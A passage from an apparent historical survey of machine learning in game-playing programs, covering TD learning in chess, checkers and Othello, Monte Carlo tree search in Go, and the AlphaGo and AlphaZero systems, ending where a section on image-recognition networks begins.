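Tesauro's doubts about games without dice soon seemed justified. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that no experiment with another game had come close to TD-Gammon's success. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described a widespread belief that TD-Gammon's approach was "a special case that only worked in backgammon". They wrote that early attempts to use the same method in chess, Go and checkers had been less successful, perhaps because those games lack dice.

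Yet a year earlier, in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (2012), Silver, Sutton and Müller wrote that TD learning had achieved master-level play in chess and checkers as well as backgammon. Silver co-wrote both papers. The two statements are compatible because TD learning can be used for tasks of very different difficulty. In the successful chess and checkers programs, people chose the features of a position that mattered and TD learning set their weights, whereas Tesauro's first self-taught networks had to find useful features themselves.

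### NeuroChess

Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess (1995) used a neural network to evaluate chess positions. It learned by TD to predict the outcome of the game, and also learned to predict the position's features two moves later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's first paper on its program AlphaZero, reports that NeuroChess won 13 per cent of its games against GNU Chess, a free program, with its search fixed at a depth of two plies.

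This result is worse than it looks. Thrun gave NeuroChess's network 175 hand-made features rather than just the bare board, and because the search depth was fixed, the network's slowness did not count against it. It would probably have done even worse in a normal timed game.

Tactics are a large part of the difficulty. If a bishop that shields its queen from an enemy rook moves one square, the queen may be lost on the next move. Two nearly identical positions can therefore differ in value by roughly nine pawns. To score such positions correctly, an evaluation function has to detect the threat, check whether the queen can escape, and check whether the bishop's move created a larger threat elsewhere. Chess programs leave this work to search, which plays out the captures and applies the evaluation function to the quieter positions that follow.

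### KnightCap

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001), in *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, adapted TD learning to programs that search deeply. They ruled out neural networks as too slow for deep search, so their program, KnightCap, scored positions with a weighted sum of features such as castling, doubled pawns and king safety. A weighted sum also had a theoretical advantage, since TD learning provably comes close to the best weights for it under certain conditions, and no such guarantee exists for a network with hidden layers. Mnih and his co-authors recall that after other researchers showed that related methods could make a network's estimates diverge, most of the field concentrated on linear functions.

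TD-Gammon corrected its evaluation of the positions that occurred in the game. KnightCap's method, TDLeaf(λ), instead corrects the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line of play that the search has found, because the current position takes its score from there. If *l*ₜ is the position at the end of the best line found at move *t*, and J is the evaluation function, the change in the weights after a game of *N* positions is

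Δ*w* = α Σₜ ∇J(*l*ₜ) Σⱼ λ^(*j*−*t*) *d*ⱼ, with *d*ⱼ = J(*l*ⱼ₊₁) − J(*l*ⱼ)

Both sums stop at *N* − 1, *j* starts at *t*, and the result of the game replaces the last evaluation. For a weighted sum, the gradient ∇J is the list of feature values at *l*ₜ. Suppose the search predicts a line in which KnightCap ends up a pawn ahead but with doubled pawns, and scores it at +1.0. One move later, the score is +0.2. The difference is −0.8, so the update lowers the weight of every feature that KnightCap has more of than its opponent at the end of the first line. Doubled pawns started with a weight of zero, so they now count slightly against the side that has them. KnightCap also ignored most increases in its score unless it had predicted the opponent's move, because otherwise it would have learned to expect its opponents to blunder.

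KnightCap learned by playing people and other programs on an internet chess server. At the start, a knight or a bishop was worth 4 pawns, a rook 6 and a queen 12, and all other weights were zero. With these weights, its rating after 25 games was 1650, an ordinary club player's level. After three days and 308 games of learning it was 2150, which is comparable with a human master. Two repeat runs ended at a similar level. Baxter and his colleagues then varied the starting weights and the opponents:

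| Starting weights | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values only | Internet players | 308 | Rating rose from 1650 to 2150 |
| Every weight equal to one pawn | Internet players | More than 1,000 | Rating rose from about 1250 to 1550 |
| Piece values only | Itself | 600 | Scored 11 per cent against the version that had learned on the internet |

The second row is the best of three runs. Starting with piece values put KnightCap close to many good settings, and even a small bonus for castling changed its choice between moves that left the material equal. The server also helped because most people there preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap met stronger players as it improved. Those players led it into positions it had misjudged.

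KnightCap's learned weights were 50 to 100 rating points better than a set the team wrote by hand. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 50, so this margin is small. But learning made it easy to add features, and the program eventually had 5,872 weights and often beat international masters at fast chess.

### What a slow evaluation costs

Baxter and colleagues admitted that faster programs routinely beat KnightCap badly. KnightCap easily beat Crafty, then the best free chess program, when Crafty was limited to the same search depth. But KnightCap ran about ten times slower, so Crafty searched deeper in a normal game.

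The cost of a slow evaluation function is easy to estimate. Chess programs of the time used alpha-beta search, which skips moves once it has proved that they cannot affect the choice. With about 35 legal moves in a position, a well-ordered alpha-beta search examines roughly √35, or 6, times as many positions for each extra ply. If the evaluation function becomes *s* times slower, and evaluation takes up nearly all the computing time, the search loses

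log *s* / log 6 plies

If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, a program that can evaluate a million positions before it must move can search to a depth of log 1,000,000 / log 6 = 7.7 plies. With an evaluation function ten times slower, it reaches 6.4 plies, and with one a hundred times slower, 5.1. Chess programmers in the 1980s valued an extra ply at roughly 200 rating points at such depths. At that rate, a tenfold slowdown lowers the program's rating by about 260 points and a hundredfold slowdown by about 510. A player rated 510 points below an opponent can expect to score about 5 per cent.

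If a network ran a hundred times slower than a simple formula, its better judgment of positions would therefore have had to be worth more than 500 points just to match the formula. In backgammon the same slowdown would have mattered little, because no program could search deeply and, as Baxter and his co-authors noted, a shallow search was good enough against people. In chess, a program that looked only one ply ahead would lose nearly every game against reasonable opponents and learn to rate every position as lost.

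The estimate also shows that a network could win either by running much faster or by helping the program search fewer moves. Baxter and his colleagues raised the second possibility, writing that an effective way of "learning to search selectively" could bring far greater improvement than a better evaluation function.

### Self-play without dice

KnightCap learned poorly from self-play, but it played only 600 games against itself, while TD-Gammon trained on hundreds of thousands. Its failure is only weak evidence that self-play needs dice to keep the games varied.

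*Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) later reported much more success with self-play. Alan Blair, Pollack's partner in the backgammon experiment, was a co-author. The paper's chess program, Meep, began with small random weights and learned only from games against itself, yet played at master level against people on the internet. According to the AlphaZero paper, it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. KnightCap had corrected its evaluation of one position per search, but Meep corrected its evaluation of every position in the search tree, moving each one towards the value that the search had calculated. A single search therefore gave it many examples to learn from. Like KnightCap, Meep used a weighted sum of hand-made features, so its success does not show that a network could have learned in the same way.

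Variety is still a practical concern in self-play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares two untrained networks that assign a probability to each possible move. One spread its probabilities so evenly that its three most probable moves totalled only about 0.11, while the other gave almost all the probability to a single move. The two networks produced different games and therefore different training data. The project adjusted its networks before training so that they all started with a similar spread.

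### Checkers

Arthur Samuel had already used an early form of TD learning in a checkers program in the 1950s. By the 1990s the best checkers program was Chinook, from the University of Alberta, which took the man-machine world title in 1994. It searched at least 19 plies ahead and had a database of exact values for every position with eight or fewer pieces. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features, like KnightCap's.

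Chinook's developers tried early on to automate the choice of weights. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, in 1990 Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the method used for the chess machine Deep Thought, adjusting weights until the program preferred the moves that experts played. Nothing they tried worked as well as tuning by hand. TD learning was more successful, and *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* (Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila, 2001) reported that the weights it learned could compete with those that people had tuned over five years.

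This was an achievement because game programmers had doubted that learned weights could match the best hand-tuned ones. But it did more to save labour than to strengthen Chinook. The features, search and database were the same, and the database made the evaluation function less important because many searches ended in positions whose exact values it already contained.

A neural network also did fairly well at checkers. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel gave their networks only the positions of the pieces and the difference between the two sides' piece counts. They had the networks play one another, discarded the losers and made randomly altered copies of the winners, much as Pollack and Blair had done with a single backgammon champion. After several hundred generations, the best network could compete with human experts. It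 is a partial exception to the rule that networks failed when they had to find their own features. However, HPCwire (2000) reported that the program still lost to some people and was far weaker than Chinook, which no human player could match.

### Othello

In the 1990s, the strongest Othello program used a learned evaluation function. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any line of opposing discs they enclose, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, describes his program Logistello, which dominated computer Othello for several years. In August 1997 it beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to nil on an ordinary personal computer.

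Logistello scored a position by looking up a weight for the pattern of discs on each of the board's rows, columns, diagonals, edges and corners, and adding the weights. Its tables stored a weight for every possible arrangement. Each square can be empty, white or black, so the eight squares along an edge have 3⁸ = 6,561 arrangements, and a block of nine squares in a corner has 3⁹ = 19,683. With separate tables for 13 stages of the game, the program had about 1.2 million weights, about fifty times as many as TD-Gammon had in 1992. Most were irrelevant to any one position, and the program could still search 160,000 positions a second.

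Buro set the weights by regression instead of TD learning. He took several million positions from Logistello's games against itself and labelled each with its final score under best play, or an approximation of it. He then chose the weights that minimized the total squared error. An earlier version had estimated the value of each arrangement separately, ignoring that patterns overlap and often occur together. The new version estimated all the weights jointly from the same patterns and examples.

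Buro measured the gain by giving the earlier version a deeper search. Each figure below is the percentage of games that the earlier version won in a tournament of 140:

| Depth of the new version (plies) | Same depth (%) | Earlier version one ply deeper (%) | Earlier version two plies deeper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 59 | 83 |
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 70 |
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 61 |
| 7 | 26 | 44 | 48 |
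| 9 | 32 | 38 | 54 |

At the greater depths, the earlier version had to search two plies deeper to play equally well, which Buro equates with having a computer about ten times faster. At a depth of one ply, the better evaluation was worth less than one extra ply, so deeper search did not make a good evaluation function less valuable in these tests.

Neural networks were much less successful at Othello. *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello* describes three designs that played at novice to intermediate level. The best learned to value some squares more than others and picked up some patterns related to the number of available moves. Logistello's tables could also express complicated relations among squares, but each table needed only one lookup.

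Logistello combined human choices with learned values. Buro chose which groups of squares the program examined, and regression determined what each arrangement was worth. The program became stronger when he removed its hand-made measure of available moves, which experts consider essential. He suggested chess and Go as good candidates for the same approach, and wrote that the key to better programs in both was a better evaluation function.

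### Giraffe and AlphaZero

Deep networks began to play respectable chess in the 2010s. In 2015 Matthew Lai, a master's student at Imperial College London, trained a network called Giraffe with TDLeaf, the method used for KnightCap. Giraffe played at about the level of an international master, well below the best programs, but it showed that a network could evaluate chess positions well enough to make up for its slowness. The AlphaZero paper puts DeepChess, another network from the same period, at strong grandmaster level.

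AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, was far stronger. It grew out of the Go program AlphaGo and started with the rules of chess, random weights and no human games. Its network estimated the result of the game and gave each legal move a probability, which the program used to concentrate its search on promising moves. The network learned to predict the final results of the program's games against itself, which corresponds to TD learning with λ = 1. It also learned to predict which moves the search would select, so each improvement in the network made the next search better. During training, the program added random noise to the move probabilities as a substitute for the dice in backgammon.

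AlphaZero's training was on a far larger scale than anything in the 1990s. It played 44 million training games, compared with TD-Gammon's 1.5 million and KnightCap's 308. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The run took nine hours, so one of the 5,000 processors alone would have needed about five years to generate the games.

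AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. A program 875 times slower would search nearly four plies less deeply by the alpha-beta estimate, but AlphaZero made up for this by examining far fewer moves. It had learned to search selectively, as Baxter and his co-authors had hoped a program might.

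Critics objected to the conditions. Stockfish had little memory for its search and a fixed minute per move, so it could not spend more time on difficult positions. The two programs also ran on very different hardware. DeepMind responded in 2018 by publishing the results of a 1,000-game match played under conditions closer to those of a normal tournament. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its lead fell from about 100 rating points to about 50, but luck is unlikely to explain so many more wins than losses.

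AlphaZero never entered a public tournament, so the best evidence of whether learned evaluation had overtaken hand-written evaluation comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that copied AlphaZero's design. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in spring 2019 and again in spring 2020. Stockfish won the final in summer 2020, still using a hand-written evaluation function. Neither approach had a settled lead by then, so AlphaZero's 2017 match marks only the earliest date at which learned evaluation could have moved ahead.

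### Small networks in a fast search

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020. Yu Nasu had developed the design, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. It keeps the deep alpha-beta search, and its network is fast enough to run at every position the search needs to score.

Each input unit stands for a combination such as "White's king on g1 and a black knight on f4". There are about 41,000 combinations for each side's king, but at most 30 apply at once, because the board has at most 30 pieces other than the kings. The first layer has 256 units for each side, and each unit adds up the weights of the inputs that apply. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another on, so the program subtracts one set of weights from the stored sums and adds another. For both sides together, this takes about 1,000 additions and subtractions,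 instead of the roughly 15,000 needed to recalculate the sums. Only a king move forces the program to rebuild the sums for that side. The remaining layers are small and use whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary processors do quickly.

The first Stockfish network had about ten million parameters, nearly all in the layer that the program updates this way. In the developers' own tests, it made Stockfish more than 80 rating points stronger, even though it evaluated positions more slowly. It was trained on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored with its old evaluation function and a moderate search, so it learned to estimate the result of that search in a single step.

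The firmest date for the crossover in chess is 2020, when the leading program, Stockfish, adopted a learned evaluation. Its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in early 2024, and its 2025 and 2026 releases score positions with NNUE networks alone. Leela Chess Zero, its usual rival, evaluates far fewer positions but uses a much larger network, a transformer, which is built around attention. Since 2021 Stockfish's developers have trained its networks largely on positions from Leela's games against itself.

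## Go: neural players from 1994 to AlphaGo

Chess programmers had hand-written evaluation formulas that worked well, but Go programmers did not, so a learned evaluation function faced weaker competition in Go. The first promising Go network dates from 1994, but networks took the lead only in 2015. In between, a search method that needed very little learning overtook both the networks and the hand-written programs.

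Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Stones do not move once placed. A player captures a connected group of opposing stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

### Why the chess recipe failed

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey, gives Go about 200 possible moves per turn and about 300 turns per game, compared with 37 moves and 57 turns for chess. By the alpha-beta estimate used earlier for chess, a program that can evaluate a million positions looks about 5 plies ahead in Go and nearly 8 in chess. Yet even beginners sometimes read 60 plies ahead, as Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994) observed in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*.

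The number of moves is only part of the difficulty. Learners often play on a nine-by-nine board, which has about as many moves per turn as chess and fewer possible positions. Coulom (2006) pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that chess methods failed there too.

The greater problem was scoring a position. Counting pieces gives a chess program a rough idea of who is ahead. Gelly and Silver call such simple measures "next to worthless" in Go in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (2011). A player with less territory may have stones well placed to gain more, and a group of stones may be doomed long before the opponent removes it. Searching until the captures are over, as chess programs do, doesn't help much, because most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available.

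Programmers therefore wrote down what experts knew. The leading programs of the 1990s used thousands of hand-entered patterns to suggest moves and small local searches to predict which groups would survive. Each new rule could interfere with the old ones, so the programs became steadily harder to improve.

Go ranks show how weak these programs were. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu and work up to 1 kyu, then continue from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game begins. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The best hand-written programs reached about 6 kyu, the level of an average club player, on the internet Go server KGS.

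### A network with fewer than 500 weights

Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, at the Salk Institute, first copied TD-Gammon as directly as they could. Their network took the 81 points of a small board as input, passed them through 40 hidden units and predicted the final margin of victory. It learned by TD from games against itself. In place of dice, the program chose moves at random, favoring those it rated higher, and gradually reduced the randomness. The network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program.

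They then redesigned the network around the structure of Go. A backgammon winner has removed all their checkers by the end, but most Go stones stay where the players put them, so the final position shows who won each part of the board. The new network had one output for each point, which learned to predict whether that point would belong to Black (+1) or White (−1), and the sum of the outputs gave the value of the position. With 81 separate results per game instead of a single final score, the network could learn from a player's good play in one corner even if that player lost narrowly.

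The hidden layers used convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, moves across the board. At each point, the network multiplies the weights by the stones underneath and adds the products to map where a certain pattern occurs. A shared five-by-five kernel needs 25 weights, compared with 6,561 for connecting 81 inputs to 81 hidden units separately. Sharing the weights also lets the network recognize a shape anywhere on the board after learning it in one place. Since the edge of the board changes the value of a shape, the team gave each unit its own bias and made some kernels extra wide.

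They also built in the symmetry between the colours. They encoded a black stone as +1 and a white one as −1 and used response curves symmetric about zero, so swapping all the colours and the player to move reversed the sign of the evaluation. Rotating or reflecting the board also leaves the value of a Go position unchanged. Enforcing this second symmetry helped the network during play but slowed its learning, for reasons the team could not find, so they enforced it only in play.

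The resulting network had fewer than 500 weights, about a seventh as many as the plain one. Trained only on games against itself, it passed Wally after 3,000 games, about 220 times fewer than the plain network needed. This is strong evidence that a suitable design can replace much training, although the team changed both the reward and the connections without separating their effects.

Training against skilled opponents helped further. The best-known version trained first against Wally, which the team weakened with random moves to match the network's strength. After about 2,000 games, the network began to adapt to Wally's quirks and got worse against other programs. The team then trained it against The Many Faces of Go, a leading commercial program, and after another 1,000 games it could reliably beat that program.

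Many Faces was playing at a low level, however. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), a later account by the same researchers, gives the level as 2 to 3 out of 20, which essentially disabled the program's deep lookahead. The researchers considered this fair because their own program looked only one move ahead, and it was a fair comparison of evaluation functions. But lookahead was part of what made Many Faces a leading program, so the result is weak evidence of how close the network was to the incumbent. The network had also played its last 1,000 training games against the opponent it was tested on. The 1994 abstract included the qualifier "at a low playing level", but the 2001 abstract omits it and calls the network's evaluation superior to that of a commercial program.

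The network didn't get a proper trial on the full board either. Weights learned on the small board gave it a usable starting point, but the team lacked the computing power to train it thoroughly. According to *Nici Schraudolph’s go networks*, a review last updated in 2000, the networks were too slow for full-sized games and the researchers shelved the project for lack of time.

### NeuroGo and the evolved networks

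Markus Enzenberger in Munich combined learning with some of the knowledge in conventional programs. The resulting program, NeuroGo, described in *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996), treated each connected string of stones as a single unit. Hand-written code listed facts about each string, such as its liberties and whether the opponent could capture it in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board. The code also decided which strings and empty points were related, and connected the network's units accordingly. Another routine overrode the network's output for certain groups it identified as impossible to capture.

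NeuroGo learned only by playing itself. After every 500 games, Enzenberger tested it in 100 games against Many Faces at level 8, and the largest version matched Many Faces after about 4,500 training games. This was better evidence than the 1994 result because the opponent was stronger and had not been used in training. But the board was still nine by nine, and much of NeuroGo's evaluation of positions, like KnightCap's, came from hand-written code.

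Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1997), at the University of Texas, instead gave their networks no knowledge of Go. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, they bred networks by selection and mutation, scoring each by its results against Wally. The networks took an average of 20 generations to win three quarters of their games on a five-by-five board, 50 on seven by seven and 260 on nine by nine. With 200 networks in each generation, 260 generations implies at least 52,000 games. The nine-by-nine training took up to five days of computing, and the team estimated that the full board might need tens of thousands of generations and more than a year.

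The Texas experiments also showed that a win over one program can be misleading. A network that evolved against the ordinary Wally on the seven-by-seven board quickly learned to beat it, but then lost easily to a weaker version that played a random move 10 per cent of the time. It even lost some games to a player that moved entirely at random, because it had learned a few sequences that exploited Wally's fixed patterns of play. Networks that evolved against the partly random version took longer to learn but could beat both versions of Wally.

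Richards and colleagues estimated from handicap games against Wally that their method had gained the equivalent of about ten stones on a full board. This estimate is not very reliable because it depends on a rough conversion between board sizes and a single weak opponent. In 2004, van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk still considered TD learning promising for Go, citing NeuroGo's good result in a 2002 tournament, but wrote that TD learning had not led to a breakthrough like the one in backgammon.

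### Monte Carlo tree search

The breakthrough came from a way to estimate who is ahead without writing an evaluation function. The program plays many random games, called playouts, from the current position to the end and counts how often each side wins. Playouts are easy to score because by the end the board is nearly full and the doomed groups are usually gone. If most random continuations favour Black, Black's position is probably easier to play, so the estimate is useful even though the method looks crude.

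Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program on this principle in 1993, one year before the Salk network. In his slides *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, Coulom says nobody took it seriously. Plain playouts have a serious weakness. They overrate a move that can be refuted by only one precise reply if random opponents seldom find it.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone corrected this by combining playouts with a growing search tree, a method now called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

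1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree built so far.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, finish the game with a random playout.
3. Add the result to the win counts of every position visited in the tree.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

A good reply wins more playouts, so the program tries it more often and lowers its estimate for the move that the reply answers. The tree grows deep along strong lines of play and stays shallow elsewhere.

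The program also has to give moves with poor early results another chance. The standard rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in the same year, chooses the move with the highest

*W*/*n* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *W* its number of wins, *N* the number of playouts through the position, and *c* a constant. Suppose *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5. Move A has won 48 of 80 playouts and move B 10 of 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the program tries B next, despite its lower win rate. If B loses that playout, its score falls to 0.71 and the program returns to A.

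Crazy Stone was not immediately better than the hand-written programs. It won a small online tournament ahead of GNU Go and NeuroGo, which Coulom attributed partly to luck. In longer matches on the nine-by-nine board, it won 25 per cent of its games against GNU Go with four minutes per game and 36 per cent with sixteen, while GNU Go used about 22 seconds. Although the improvement with extra time was promising, Coulom doubted that searching the whole board would be reasonable at full size. About a year later, his slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* ranked the program at 2 kyu on the full board, ahead of all the hand-written programs.

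The program MoGo then added a shortcut that suits Go particularly well. A good move often stays good whatever happens elsewhere on the board, so MoGo also credited a move with wins in playouts where it appeared later. MoGo could then roughly estimate the value of many moves after only a few playouts. As a move collected more playouts of its own, MoGo relied less on the shortcut.

By about 2011, a Monte Carlo program called Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, nine ranks above the best hand-written programs and within the top 5 per cent of the server's ranked players. In 2009 the program Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a top professional, in an even game on the nine-by-nine board. On the full board, programs still needed large handicaps against top professionals. MoGo won one game against Zhou in 2009 with a seven-stone handicap. But Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues concluded in *Current Frontiers in Computer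 Go*, based on another event that year, that seven stones were not enough against top professionals.

These programs used some learning, but only to support the search, much as networks supplied features to speech recognizers in the 2000s. Coulom extracted about 30,000 local patterns automatically to guide the search and the playouts, and MoGo at first used TD learning to give new positions in its tree a starting value. More skilful playouts did not always help, because a playout player that was too predictable repeated its mistakes in every playout, which made the estimates worse.

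A neural network could have matched the leading Go programs in 1996 by playing at 6 kyu or below, but by 2011 it had to play much better, at 4 dan.

### Networks as move predictors

When researchers returned to neural networks for Go, they trained them to predict an expert's next move from a position in a recorded game, which is easier than judging who is winning. Every move in a game record serves as a labelled example, and a search can use a good predictor to choose which moves to examine.

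In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair (2008) combined several networks and predicted 36.9 per cent of the moves in professional games. Their best single network predicted 34 per cent with fewer than 10,000 parameters. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained deeper networks and reached 41.1 per cent on one collection of games and 44.4 per cent on another. They shared weights to build the board's rotations and reflections into the networks. The same constraint had hindered learning at Salk, but it improved Clark and Storkey's results considerably.

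Their networks also played whole games, choosing the most probable move without any lookahead. They consistently beat GNU Go and took some games from Fuego, and Clark and Storkey estimated their strength at about 4 or 5 kyu. Within weeks, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Sutskever and David Silver reported an accuracy of 55 per cent for a twelve-layer network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network beat GNU Go in 97 per cent of games. Against Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program, it won about 47 per cent when Pachi had 10,000 playouts per move and 11 per cent when Pachi had 100,000. By the end of 2014, a network without search was far stronger than the old hand-written programs but still weaker than Monte Carlo search.

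A shortage of data doesn't explain why this took until 2014. Schraudolph and colleagues called recorded games a promising source of data in 1994. In 2001 they estimated that about 500,000 games by professionals and serious amateurs were available in machine-readable form, more than the 160,000 later used to train AlphaGo's move predictor.

Computing power explains more, though not for the smallest networks. If a network of 10,000 parameters applies each weight at all 361 points, one pass through ten million positions takes about 3.6 × 10¹³ weight updates. The special processors that the Berkeley speech group used in 1998 could have done this in less than a day. So a predictor like the one of 2008 was possible in the 1990s, but no search method of the time could have benefited much from it. AlphaGo's predictor had about 3.9 million weights and processed over five billion positions in training,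 counting repeats. By the same arithmetic, training it on the Berkeley machine would have taken more than four centuries.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, put networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. It had three learned parts:

- The policy network, with thirteen layers, gave each legal move a probability. It trained on about 30 million positions from KGS games between strong amateurs and predicted 57.0 per cent of their moves. Its inputs included hand-made features such as liberties and ladders, but without most of these it still predicted 55.7 per cent.
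- The value network estimated the probability of winning from a position, the task that had defeated programmers for decades.
- A fast playout player used simple patterns. It predicted only 24.2 per cent of expert moves but needed about two millionths of a second for each, while the policy network needed three thousandths.

The value network was the hardest to train. When trained on positions from the human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Taking only one position from each game solved this, but required far more games than people had ever recorded on KGS at that level. The team therefore improved a copy of the policy network by having it play earlier versions of itself, then used it to generate 30 million games. The value network's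 error fell to about 0.23 on new positions, nearly the same as on the training positions.

During play, AlphaGo chose moves in the tree by adding a bonus to each move's average value so far:

*Q* + *c* *P* √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* and *n* count visits as before. AlphaGo tried moves with a high *P* early, and the bonus shrank with every visit. At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one playout.

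The single-machine version of AlphaGo used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including the strongest commercial ones, Crazy Stone and Zen. A larger version with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. The results against other programs, rather than those against people, are the proper evidence of a crossover, and they were decisive.

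The team also removed parts of the single-machine version and rated the resulting programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. When they removed the policy network, a pattern-based predictor that needed less computation guided the search instead.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| No value network | Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
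| No playouts | Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No policy network | No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Value network only | No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | Yes | No | No | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 on the same scale. AlphaGo surpassed it with any two of its three parts, but not with only one. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, followed by the playouts at 713 and the value network at 474. Even a loss of 474 points would reduce a program's expected score against the complete version to about 6 per cent. The value network was the nearest equivalent to what Schraudolph and colleagues had tried to build in 1994. Without it, AlphaGo was still far stronger than Crazy Stone, but it was weaker than Crazy Stone when it had only the value network to judge positions and no policy network.

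Like the neural networks in speech recognition, AlphaGo won by keeping much of the system it replaced. It took playouts from earlier Monte Carlo programs, and they added 713 Elo points even though the value network also evaluated positions. The two methods apparently made different mistakes.

More hardware during play is a weaker explanation. With one graphics processor instead of eight, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, still above Crazy Stone. The large version had 22 times as many graphics processors as the single-machine version but gained only 250 points. Computing power mattered much more during training. The policy network alone took about three weeks to train on 50 graphics processors.

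### AlphaGo Zero

The 1994 network had to discover its own features, but its best version needed other programs as good opponents. AlphaGo Zero needed neither human games nor other programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random weights, the rules, and the current and recent positions of the stones. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value of the position, and the program used no playouts.

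Training worked much as it later did in AlphaZero, with the network learning to predict the winner, *z*, and the search's choice of moves. For each move in a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations through its search tree and used the share of visits that each move received, **π**, as the target for **p**. Apart from a term that kept the weights small, training minimized

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

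Schraudolph and colleagues had found that networks learned slowly from self-play, partly because a beginner playing itself never meets a skilled opponent. AlphaGo Zero played better with search than its network did alone, so the network always had a somewhat stronger player to learn from.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's specialized processors, while its opponent used 48. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day. Tesauro had also found in backgammon that a self-taught network became stronger than one trained on human games.

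Better network design again contributed a great deal. Using the games from one training run, the team compared the old convolutional design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, making very deep networks easier to train. The residual design added more than 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

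AlphaGo Zero had roughly 23 million weights, tens of thousands of times as many as the Salk network, and played about 1,600 times as many training games. It still needed search to play at full strength, and a larger version that trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search but 3,055 when it simply played the network's preferred move. Playing without search came closest to what Schraudolph and colleagues had hoped for, strong play with almost no lookahead, and its rating was slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui.

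The 1994 Salk network learned the fate of every point, but AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learned only who had won. David Wu brought the 1994 idea back in his program KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by training its network to predict the owner of each point and the final score as well as the winner. In his tests, the program needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength without these extra targets.

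## Images: convolutional networks from cheque reading to ImageNet

The weight sharing that made the 1994 Go network so efficient had already succeeded on images. From 1989, Yann LeCun and others at AT&T Bell Laboratories used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to read cheques. But other methods were the best at recognising objects in ordinary photographs until 2012.

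### Convolution and its parameters

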